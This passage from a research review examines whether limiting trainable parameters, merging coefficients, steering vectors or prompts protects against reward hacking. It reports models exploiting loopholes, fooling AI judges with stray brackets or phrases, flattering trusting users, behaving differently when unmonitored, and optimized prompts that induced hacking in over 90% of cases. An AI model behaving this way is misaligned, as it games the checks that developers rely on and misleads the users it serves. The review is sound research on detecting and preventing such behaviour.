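| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs (passes through the training problems), the ordinary policy could no longer solve any problems without using the loophole, while all three restricted policies could still solve about half without it.

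These scores are weak evidence about which rank is best. With 1,498 problems, sampling error alone is about 1.3 percentage points for each score, so most of the differences between ranks 1, 5 and 10 could be chance. The time at which hacking begins is more informative. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps. The rank-5 and rank-10 runs did not reach that level until about step 200, and the rank-1 run had not reached it by step 400.

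Given the batch size, one epoch is about 95 steps, so the last column of the table falls near step 190, just before protection at ranks 5 and 10 begins to fail. Deng and colleagues describe the effect as a delay, which is clearly true for those two ranks. At rank 1, the restriction might have ruled out the exploit, or the model might have needed more steps to learn it.

**It is unclear whether the low dimension or the clean direction provides the protection.** Deng and colleagues did not test a random subspace of the same size. If random directions protected true reward equally well, the low dimension would be enough. If they allowed hacking or prevented all learning, the protection would depend on the clean data. Ordinary LoRA at ranks 1, 5 and 10 would also be a useful control, because it has the same limit on rank but does not fix the directions in advance.

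Their evidence that direction matters is a comparison of the main update direction at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a hacking run. But the model in the hacking run switched strategies between those steps, and learning any new behavior might change the update's direction.

Slower learning is another possible explanation. Projection discards part of the gradient, and all methods used the same learning rate. Keeping one of 2,048 output directions would shorten a gradient spread evenly over them by a factor of about 45. Real gradients are more concentrated, and Adam would undo much of the shrinkage, but ordinary training at several lower learning rates would have been a valuable control. The restricted runs probably weren't just slow, because they reached slightly higher peaks than ordinary training. But the best ordinary checkpoint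 scored 0.505, so a developer who could have stopped there would have gotten nearly all the benefit that the restricted runs showed after two epochs.

### Flat optima as a rival explanation

Reward hacking may depend less on how many parameters training can change than on what kind of solution it finds. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the weights causes a large drop. They leave the set of trainable parameters alone and change the objective to

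$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is its average proxy reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training toward flat regions, where the reward changes little if the weights move.

The argument for why flat regions should be safer assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. If the proxy scores two nearly identical answers very differently, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. Suppose that true reward differs by at most $L\delta$ between answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other, and that a share $P$ of the policy's answer pairs are that close but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

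$$2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, this comes to 0.013, whereas the loss from random guessing is 0.69. The bound supports the direction of the argument but doesn't predict a large effect. The step from flat weights to such answer pairs also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens.

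The experimental results are stronger. The table shows Qwen2.5 models' win rates on AlpacaFarm's instructions and their accuracy on grade-school math after training against an AI judge.

| Regularization | Instructions, 3B | Math, 0.5B | Math, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

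Without regularization, the math policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the 0.5B run, the gradient grew just as the hacking began. Policies of the same size had the same trainable parameters, so the table shows that a developer can greatly reduce hacking without shrinking the policy class.

The instruction results are also relevant to the run that Sun and colleagues lacked the resources for. In these experiments, which apparently trained all the weights, dropping the KL penalty lowered performance by 8.6 points on AlpacaFarm's data, whereas with LoRA it did not lower it. LoRA's supposed regularization would explain that difference, but so might the different models, reward models and run lengths.

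Deng and colleagues found much weaker results for gradient regularization, with true reward falling to 0.39 after one epoch and to zero after two. One reason could be that Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength for each model size, while Deng and colleagues report no such search. The exploits also differ. A string of brackets may fool a judge only in a narrow range of forms, but using a loophole present in every prompt is a simple rule that a model could keep following after small changes to its weights. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat but wrong solutions and could even cause hacking where these exist.

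The two explanations could both be right if low-rank training tends to end in flatter regions. Testing this would require care because the size of the gradient depends on how the update is parameterized. For example, doubling LoRA's matrix $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the policy unchanged but changes both gradients. A fair test would perturb each policy by the same KL divergence and compare the drops in proxy reward.

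### Why a collapse at high rank isn't evidence of hacking

The widest published sweep of LoRA rank in reinforcement learning seems at first to strongly favor restriction. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B on 5,399 hard math problems and scored its answers with a program that checks correctness.

| LoRA rank | Trainable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 79.3% |
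| 4 | 10.9 million | 79.3% |
| 8 | 22 million | 78.1% |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 76.2% |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 77.3% |
| 64 | 174 million | 73.1% |
| 128 | 348 million | 4.7% |
| 256 | 696 million | 2.3% |

Full training can produce every policy that rank 128 can, yet it reached 77.3%, so the abrupt failure at rank 128 cannot be explained by the policy class becoming large enough to contain an exploit. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of each weight column separately, also showed no collapse up to rank 64, the highest rank tested.

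The training curves point to instability rather than reward hacking. With larger batches of 256 answers, accuracy at ranks 64, 128 and 256 stayed near the floor throughout training, so these runs never began to learn. If the policy were hacking the reward, the proxy reward would rise. Accuracy curves alone can't rule this out, because the reward included a formatting bonus of up to 0.75, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer, and a policy could have collected that bonus without solving anything.

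Changing only the batch size also moved the failure point. Rank 64 scored 73.1% with batches of 64 but 8.7% with batches of 128, and a second random seed gave nearly the same numbers. Rank 8 dropped from 78.1% to 20.3% when the batch size rose from 64 to 256, but the cause there was too little training. One pass through the data took 168 steps instead of 674, and the policy was still improving when training ended.

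Three problems that can look alike in a table of final accuracies separate clearly when one tracks both rewards and repeats the run with an accurate reward:

| Problem | Proxy reward | True reward | With an accurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Rises | Stalls or falls | Training succeeds |
| Instability | Falls or never rises | Falls or never rises | Training also fails |
| Slow learning | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Training is also slow |

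High rank doesn't always cause a collapse. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), average reward for Qwen3-1.7B stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 at ranks from 8 to 128.

### How the learning rate interacts with rank

Kazakov and Javat kept the learning rate fixed, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each rank could shift the boundary. How much the best rate depends on rank is a matter of how one sets up LoRA. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive the relationship for an update $W' = W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed multiplier. In the usual setup, $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. For a layer of width $n$, rank $r$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step then changes the layer's output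 by an amount that grows like the larger of

$$s\,\eta\, r \quad \text{and} \quad s\,\eta^2\, r\, n.$$

This amount must stay roughly constant as the model and the rank grow, or learning will become unstable or negligible. That requires $\eta$ to be proportional to $1/\sqrt{s\,r\,n}$. If $s = 1$, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the rank, so the best rate for rank 256 is 1/16 of the best rate for rank 1. A sweep over ranks at a single learning rate would then be too slow at low ranks or unstable at high ones. If $s$ is proportional to $1/r$, the rank cancels out and one learning rate should suit every rank.

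Kazakov and Javat used the second convention, so the formula alone doesn't predict their collapse. But Chen and colleagues found that supervised training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model under this convention diverged at learning rates only slightly above the best one. When $B$ started at random and $A$ at zero, with $s = 1$, the best learning rate was the same at every rank and matched the best rate for full training. That setup would make ranks much easier to compare, although the theory covers a single trained layer and a simplified optimizer.

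### A fair comparison of ranks

No published study appears to vary LoRA rank and compare true reward at equal proxy reward. The closest result is in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), where models learned to behave differently when unmonitored, and did so to about the same degree at ranks 8, 16 and 32. However, each rank started from its own checkpoint.

Most of the parts for such an experiment already exist. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against AI judges that wrongly accept certain empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The judge supplied the only reward, and a hidden program checked whether answers were correct. To make hacking likely within 300 steps, they first mixed 14 such patterns, each at a controlled frequency, into a short round of supervised training.

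They could then use a pattern's exposure, the number of times per step that the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, to predict which pattern a policy would exploit first. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of the main runs with hacking, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off, and the time to takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

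A comparison of ranks must therefore use the same starting policy, judge and prompts. With LoRA, it is easy to use the same starting policy, since every rank starts with an update of zero and so with the same exposures. Prompt difficulty matters because the training method, GRPO, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if the judge rejects all the others, but only 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight. Hacking occurred only on hard prompts, where the accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer.

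Lyu and colleagues also show why a few hundred steps may be too few. In several runs, a second pattern, which fooled the judge more often than the first, took off later. In three runs with only two added patterns, the second displaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. A low-rank policy that looks safe at step 300 might therefore start hacking later. A run without hacking is also weak evidence that a restriction works unless full training leads to hacking under the same conditions. In one of their runs with no added patterns, the policy produced only 5 hacking answers out of 76,800, so any restriction would have appeared to work.

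The missing experiment could go as follows:

1. Start every run from one checkpoint with known exposures, and train at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 as well as with all weights.
2. Choose the learning rate for each rank in separate runs with an accurate reward. Choosing it by proxy reward in the hackable setting would favor whichever rate hacks fastest, and choosing it by true reward would use information that developers lack.
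3. Drop any setting that fails with the accurate reward, since its failure would be instability.
4. Train until each policy reaches the same series of proxy rewards, however many steps that takes, and measure true reward and KL at each one.
5. Add full training with early stopping and with several KL penalties. For trusted directions, add random subspaces of equal size.

Repeated runs could take up most of the compute. In three runs of full training by Kazakov and Javat, accuracy was 77.3%, 77.7% and 64.5%, a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If true reward varied as much, detecting a 10-point difference between two ranks with 80% probability would take about 9 runs per rank, and a 5-point difference would take about 36. Using the same random seeds for every rank might reduce the number of runs needed, since the seed with the lowest accuracy in full training also had the lowest accuracy for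 nearly every other method they repeated.

If the curves of true reward against proxy reward are the same at every rank, limiting rank only slows optimization, and early stopping would work as well. A higher curve at low rank would be the first direct evidence that restricting the update protects against hacking. The low-rank curve could also be lower, as in the five-answer example. The experiment should include at least two kinds of reward flaw, one that a simple rule exploits on every prompt and one made up of unrelated scoring errors, because a low-rank update may fit the rule easily but the unrelated errors poorly.

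## Experiments that train only merging coefficients or steering vectors

Limiting LoRA rank restricts how complex an update can be, but training still determines the update's directions. In merging, earlier training has already fixed the directions, and training the coefficients adjusts only how far the model moves along each one. A steering vector can point in any direction, but it adds the same shift for every input. Both methods usually train far fewer numbers than rank-1 LoRA. Researchers have gotten large gains from both, but they have rarely set out to test whether either resists reward hacking.

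### What a merge can reach

With one trained coefficient per expert, every possible update is a linear combination of the task vectors, so the updates lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are experts. If no update in that subspace produces an exploit, the optimizer can't find one however long it runs.

Giving each tensor its own coefficients enlarges the set of weights that training can reach, but this set is still tiny compared with the whole weight space. CoMerge's 1,445 coefficients move about 7 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, so a random change to those weights would typically have less than 0.1% of its length in the directions the coefficients can move them.

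Like any restriction, though, merging protects against an exploit only if the reachable policies exclude it. Some exploits are reachable because the experts' training already favored them. If annotators' preference for long answers influenced one expert's training, its task vector already points toward padding, and raising a single coefficient can increase the padding.

An example with two ingredients and one coefficient shows both outcomes. Let the ingredients have weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the network responded linearly to its weights, merging would average the logarithms of the answer probabilities:

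$$\pi_\lambda(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_2(y)^{\lambda}.$$

This example uses the three answers from the earlier one-parameter example: a plain answer (proxy reward 0, true reward 0), a good answer (proxy 0.8, true 1) and an exploit (proxy 1, true 0). The first ingredient gives these answers with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. The table pairs it with each of two other ingredients.

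| Second ingredient (plain, good, exploit) | Reward | $\lambda$ = 0 | $\lambda$ = 0.5 | $\lambda$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (10%, 89%, 1%) | Proxy | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| | True | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Exploiting (10%, 30%, 60%) | Proxy | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| | True | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The optimizer sets $\lambda = 1$ in both cases. With the clean partner, the exploit rate stays near 1% throughout and true reward more than doubles. With the exploiting partner, true reward peaks near $\lambda = 0.5$ and then falls, so training one coefficient is enough to cause overoptimization. The result would be worse without the limit on $\lambda$, because at $\lambda = 2$ the policy would give the exploit 99% of the time.

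Checking each ingredient separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a shared flaw can become more common in the merge than in either model. Suppose two models each use the exploit 40% of the time and otherwise give one of two worthless plain answers. The first model gives one plain answer 58% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and the second reverses those figures. If the merge averages their log-probabilities equally, it gives each plain answer 17.5% of the time and uses the exploit 65% of the time, because averaging weakens the answers the models disagree about.

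### Experiments that merge policies

Four studies adjusted such mixtures in real models. Lu, Yu and colleagues blended a supervised model with its DPO-trained version (*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, 2024). Li, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to set the coefficients for snapshots of an image generator (*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, 2026). Khalifa, Tan and colleagues searched for the best mix of 16 models left over from developing a large language model (*If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, 2024). CoMerge, from Zheng and colleagues, has by far the most coefficients.

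| Ingredients | Numbers tuned | Signal | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,445 | DPO on automatically built pairs | 12 benchmark datasets |
| Eight snapshots of an image generator | 8 | Reinforcement learning on an image-statistics score | None for the merged models |
| 16 language models with 104 billion parameters each | 16, which must sum to 1 | Search for the highest average on two or three benchmarks | Two other benchmarks |
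| A supervised model and its DPO-trained version | 1 | None, since the mix is set after training | Benchmarks in seven categories |

Zheng and colleagues needed no human labels. For 1,000 prompts from each expert's training set, they treated the expert's answer as preferred and the answer from a naive merge, in which every coefficient was 0.4, as rejected. The proxy therefore rewards resembling the right expert and differing from the naive merge. They measured quality by dividing the merged model's benchmark scores by those of the relevant expert, so a score of 1 means the merge has lost nothing on average.

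| What training could change | Rejected answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Naive merge | 0.998 |
| 1,445 coefficients | Naive merge | 0.997 |
| 5 coefficients | Naive merge | 0.982 |
| 1,445 coefficients | None (imitation of experts only) | 0.984 |
| 1,445 coefficients | Base model | 0.950 |
| Nothing (one shared coefficient, chosen beforehand) | | 0.954 |

Training 1,445 coefficients instead of billions of weights barely reduced performance. Changing the source of the rejected answers reduced it about 30 times as much, so the small policy class didn't prevent a bad proxy from doing harm. When the base model's answers were used as the rejected ones, the instruction-following score fell from 0.995 to 0.814, and the average score ended slightly below that of a simple merge with no preference training. The base model was already tuned to follow instructions, so training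 probably pushed the policy away from many good answers.

These results can't show whether training only merging coefficients delays overoptimization. Zheng and colleagues don't report how well each policy fit the preference pairs, so the policies can't be compared at equal proxy reward. For both full training and CoMerge, they also report the checkpoint with the best benchmark performance, which would hide any later decline.

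The results for smaller models support restriction a little more. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, CoMerge averaged 0.970 over three runs, and full DPO scored 0.962 in one run. With Gemma 2 2B, CoMerge scored 0.932 and full DPO scored 0.930. The Llama gap is larger than the standard deviation across CoMerge's runs, which was 0.003, but full DPO's variation between runs is unknown.

The Gemma experiments also show how hard it can be to tell a mislabeled pair from a useful one. An AI judge scored the rejected answer higher than the preferred one in 1,086 of 5,000 pairs. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs, the average score fell from 0.934 to 0.915. Either the judge was often wrong, or its ratings of general quality were a poor guide to which labels would improve the merge.

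### When the reward is also the test

Li and colleagues merged eight checkpoints of the image generator EDM2, saved at regular intervals during training, aiming for a low Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID uses a single neural network to extract features from generated and real images, then compares the features' means and covariances. A small network proposed the eight merging coefficients, and reinforcement learning trained it to lower the FID of the merged models' images.

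FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 for one size of generator and from 2.57 to 2.52 for another. The improvement is notable because the starting values already came from an extensive grid search over ways of merging. But FID was both the reward and the only result reported for these merges, so the drop could reflect better images or only a closer match in feature statistics.

The same paper reports independent measures for a different generator, SiT, with all its weights trained on the FID reward. FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77, and a similar distance based on another network's features fell by 28%. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers, fell by 3.5%. Most of the FID improvement therefore looks real, but this result is not direct evidence about the eight coefficients.

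Li and colleagues also trained SiT on ImageReward, a model that scores one image at a time. The images lost their variety and filled with rainbow patterns, and FID rose to 34.26. Training only merging coefficients on ImageReward would test the span argument directly by showing whether the restriction prevents this failure. Checkpoints from ordinary training have presumably never learned to draw such patterns, so the exploit should be hard to reach by merging them.

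### Search over recycled models

Khalifa and colleagues come closer to separating proxy reward from true reward. They merged 16 models, half from supervised training and half from preference training. To choose the merging weights, they used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that samples sets of weights and shifts later samples toward those that scored well. The weights couldn't be negative, so the search could only blend the models, not extrapolate beyond them. After 50 candidates, they tested the best merge on two benchmarks not used in the search: MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, and LBPP, a set of programming problems.

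The table shows how the best merge differed from a plain average of all 16 models.

| Benchmarks in the search | Change in their average | Change on MT-Bench | Change on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and instruction following | +2.0 points | −0.06 | +2.5 points |
| Programming and multistep reasoning | +1.7 points | +0.10 | −1.3 points |
| General knowledge and instruction following | +1.2 points | −0.04 | +1.9 points |

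The proxy score rose each time, while the other benchmarks showed no consistent loss and no clear gain. LBPP has only 161 problems, so its changes amount to two to four problems. Some of the proxy gain may be luck, because the search chose the winner and measured its score on the same questions. The search tried only 50 candidates, so the experiment tests only mild optimization pressure.

One model's behavior on its own was a poor guide to what it contributed to a merge, which supports the warning about inspecting ingredients separately. The model was trained only on code and scored zero on multistep reasoning because it answered every question with a program. Yet it had a weight of 9% in the best merge for programming and reasoning, more than the 6.25% it would have had under equal weighting, and that merge beat every individual model on the reasoning benchmark.

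### Interpolating between supervised and preference-trained models

If preference training damages a model's other abilities, moving part of the way back toward the supervised model might restore them. Lu and colleagues report that merging does this but lowers preference scores. Their results for simple linear merging follow this pattern less clearly. In the table, the benchmark score averages tests in areas such as math, coding and reading, while AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers.

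| Model | Measure | Supervised | After DPO | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

DPO hadn't lowered any model's average benchmark score, so merging had little lost performance to restore. Both merged Qwen models scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than either of the models they combined, and the merged Llama model scored lower on the benchmarks than either of the models it combined. Merging weights evidently doesn't guarantee behavior between that of the original models, although some of these differences are small enough to be noise.

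Another merging method, DARE, fits the expected trade-off better. It randomly drops part of each model's changes before combining them. Compared with DPO alone, it raised the benchmark average by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all three models. It lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.7 and 1.6 points on the two Qwen models but raised it on Llama-3-8B.

The benchmarks are a more independent measure than AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 ranked the answers in the training data, and AlpacaEval 2 also uses a GPT-4-based judge, so the rankings and the judge could favor the same flaws.

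The clearest sign of protection in this work comes from a method that doesn't restrict the number of trained weights. At every training step, Lu and colleagues mixed the DPO update with the changes from supervised training. When they weakened the KL penalty on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a hundredth of its usual strength, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.25 with ordinary DPO, well below the supervised model's 6.97, but stayed above 6.9 with repeated merging. Since training could still change all the weights, the pull toward a known good direction seems to have mattered.

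### Merging reward models changes the proxy

Some defenses against reward hacking merge reward models instead of policies. They try to make the score harder to exploit but don't restrict the policy class. Their results therefore aren't evidence for restricting the optimizer, even though the merging arithmetic is the same.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) uses an equal-weight average of several reward models as the proxy. The models start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same preference data, but they use different training settings and see the data in a different order. Each model tends to memorize different mistakes in the labels, and averaging dilutes those mistakes.

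A simplified two-layer reward model shows why averaging weights can dilute errors more than averaging scores. Suppose one of ten training runs has learned a false pattern, which its first layer detects and its second layer rewards. Averaging the ten scores leaves a tenth of the error, while averaging the weights leaves a tenth of the detector and a tenth of the reward, so a hundredth of the error remains. If all ten runs have learned to reward long answers, neither average reduces that preference.

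Ramé and colleagues trained policies to summarize text and tracked a separate control reward. The control reward rose and then fell, as in other overoptimization experiments, but averaging more reward models delayed the fall. A policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The AI judge for these comparisons came from the same labeling procedure as the preference data, so the test would not detect any bias in the labels.

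In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train merging coefficients, but inside the reward model. They copy parts of a language model into eight experts and train the resulting reward model on preference data. One expert is always active, and a router chooses among the other seven for each token. They then merge all eight back into an ordinary reward model, fixing the always-active expert's coefficient and tuning the other seven coefficients on 1,000 preference pairs.

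When policies based on a 1.1-billion-parameter model were trained against an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. Against the merged reward model, it peaked higher and declined less. But merging may not have caused this improvement. In the version that used six of the seven optional experts at a time, gold reward generally kept rising with the unmerged reward model but peaked and then fell with the merged one. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so errors it shares with the reward models are hard to detect.

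A developer could combine the two approaches by training a small update against a merged reward model. An experiment on that combination would need to vary each part separately. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a better proxy for a benefit of the small update.

### Steering vectors trained on a reward

Most evidence on steering language models comes from math. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer and matched or nearly matched full training, both in their bias-only adaptation study and in a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). Both studies rewarded the model for solving math problems, which is close to what the tests measured, so they show that steering vectors can learn something useful but not what happens when the reward is flawed.

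The follow-up also found that the last layer's vector acted mainly on the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. These openings are harmless in math, but some exploits are also just opening phrases. In the earlier loophole experiments, the AI judges wrongly accepted answers that consisted only of "Thought process:".

A larger test used images. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that turns random noise into an image over many steps. They added vectors, each 1,536 numbers long, to the 47 outputs of its 24 processing blocks, most of which have one output for image tokens and one for text tokens. Each output had separate vectors for early and late steps, and for the two passes that the model makes at each step, one with the prompt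 and one without. That comes to

$$47 \times 1{,}536 \times 2 \times 2 = 288{,}768$$

trained numbers, against 18.8 million in the LoRA updates used for comparison. The vectors were the same for every prompt.

The steering vectors started at zero and were trained by reinforcement learning on two rewards. One was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer, and the other checked whether a program could read the requested text in the image. The vectors reached 103.6% of the LoRA-tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% on text. Both confidence intervals lie entirely above 100%, so restricting training to steering vectors did not limit the proxy reward.

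It may seem strange that one fixed shift can help a model write different words in different images. The frozen model supplies the dependence on the prompt. In a simplified case, an image token devotes a share $m$ of its attention to the prompt's words, and steering shifts the keys of all those words by the same vector $\delta$. The share then changes to $m'$, with

$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q \cdot \delta/\sqrt{d}},$$

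where $q$ is the token's query vector and $d$ is its length. If the exponent is 1, a share of 10% rises to 23%. For another token, with an exponent of −1, it falls to 4%. Exploits could depend on the prompt in the same way, so a constant vector isn't limited to crude tricks that look alike on every input.

### Image quality beyond the reward

In a study with 25 raters, images steered by vectors trained with reinforcement learning won 62% of comparisons with the original model's images for PickScore and 65% for text. They won 52% of comparisons with the LoRA-tuned models' images for both, which is consistent with a tie.

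This is close to the comparison at equal proxy reward that the LoRA experiments lack, because the restricted and less restricted policies had nearly the same proxy reward. Raters saw no clear difference in quality between them. With about 500 judgments per comparison, the margin of error is at least 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either side. Raters also judged the LoRA-tuned models better than the original, so a stronger test of the defense would use a reward that makes ordinary training produce worse images.

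Other measures did fall, but Meral and colleagues report them for a different set of vectors, which they fitted without any reward to imitate the outputs of finished LoRA-tuned models. The table compares two models tuned on PickScore, one with a KL penalty and one without, to the vectors that imitate them. Color variation and variety are shown as percentages of the original model's values.

| Measure | Tuned with KL | Vectors imitating it | Tuned without KL | Vectors imitating it |
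|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in PickScore | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Color variation | 55% | 54% | 38% | 38% |
| Variety among images for one prompt | 52% | 52% | 46% | 46% |

Scores from two other preference models, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, rose about as much for the imitating vectors as for the model tuned with KL. Muted colors may also be a matter of taste, and a simple color adjustment reproduced only 8% of the tuned model's PickScore gain, so color alone doesn't explain the higher scores. The loss of variety is more clearly a problem. Neither scoring images one at a time nor having a rater compare two images would reveal that a prompt now produces nearly the same picture every time.

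**The small policy class can reproduce the side effects almost perfectly.** The table doesn't prove that reinforcement learning on vectors alone would cause the same losses, because these vectors were fitted to tuned models. But a restriction rules out a side effect only if it excludes the policies that have it, and 288,768 numbers were enough to reproduce both the milder and the more severe version. The difference between the two versions came from the KL penalty in the original training, since the size of the policy class was the same for both.

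As a control, Meral and colleagues replaced the trained LoRA updates with random updates that had a similar overall effect, and fitted vectors to those. The fitted vectors removed 87% and 69% of the difference in outputs for the trained PickScore and text updates, but only 44% and 33% for the random versions. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to favor changes that a constant shift can approximate. If that also holds when a model learns to exploit a reward, restricting training to steering vectors would be a weak defense.

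Steering vectors do limit what a model can learn. Meral and colleagues used supervised training to teach an image model the faces of six fictional people, which the original model didn't know, then fitted steering vectors to the result. The vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81 to 91%. The steered images often had the right general look but the wrong face. An exploit that depends on precise new details may therefore be harder to learn with steering vectors than one that shifts style, such as by making answers longer or images less varied.

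## Experiments that change only the prompt

Optimizing only a model's prompt can still lead to reward hacking. In experiments by Biddulph and Carroll, optimized prompts made a model hack in more than 90% of the cases where it could. The prompts usually described the hack in plain words, so a reader could find that text and delete it.

### Text prompts and soft prompts

Methods for improving a text prompt usually have a second language model suggest new wordings. A soft prompt is instead a set of vectors that are learned by gradient training and need not correspond to any words. The measurements below all use text prompts, so they don't show how often training a soft prompt leads to hacking.

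Soft prompts may be riskier than text prompts. The word vectors of any 30-token instruction are one possible setting of a 30-vector soft prompt, so a soft prompt can produce every exploit that a text prompt of the same length can, and perhaps others. Gradient training may not find the settings that produce these exploits, but if it does, nobody can read the trained vectors as they would read an instruction.

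### How GEPA searches for a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) is a prompt optimizer that uses two language models. The executor performs the task, and the optimizer model rewrites the executor's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each user message. Biddulph and Carroll used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the executor and a stronger model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5) to do the rewriting. Each run starts from one seed prompt and repeats four steps:

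1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs the executor with it on 10 training tasks.
2. The optimizer model reads the prompt, the tasks, the executor's answers and their rewards, then writes a revised prompt.
3. The executor tries the same 10 tasks with the revised prompt. If the average reward doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
4. If it does improve, GEPA scores the revision on 50 validation tasks and adds it to the pool.

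GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation task, and it is more likely to pick prompts that score best on many. This makes it less likely that the whole run will go to revising one early success. The run ends after about 1,000 scored answers, and GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation reward. A rejected revision uses about 20 of those answers and an accepted one about 70, so a run can try at most about 50 revisions.

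Every decision in this loop depends on the proxy reward. If an instruction to exploit a flaw raises the score, GEPA keeps it.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks in which the proxy reward pays for something the true reward does not.

Hinted MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from a test of general knowledge. Half of them come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as the user's opinion, an answer listed in the question's metadata or a black square next to one option. The proxy rewards the hinted answer if there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always goes to the correct answer.

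In Targeted Sycophancy, a simulated user asks about a delusional or unsupported idea, such as being followed by the same black car. Summaries of earlier conversations show whether this user trusts AI uncritically or checks its advice. For skeptical users, both rewards favor answers that show empathy, offer a realistic explanation and mention the lack of evidence. For trusting users, the proxy rewards agreement instead.

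In Word Chain, the model must connect two words through a series of common phrases and then list reasons why each link might be invalid. An AI judge reads the whole answer and supplies the proxy reward, so admitting a weakness can lower the score. The true reward is the average of the judge's rating of the chain with all commentary removed and a score for whether the answer contains genuine self-criticism.

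### How often the optimized prompts caused hacking

The table shows the highest-scoring prompts. The hacking rate counts only test cases in which hacking was possible.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU (best prompt for each of six hint types) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 94 to 100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

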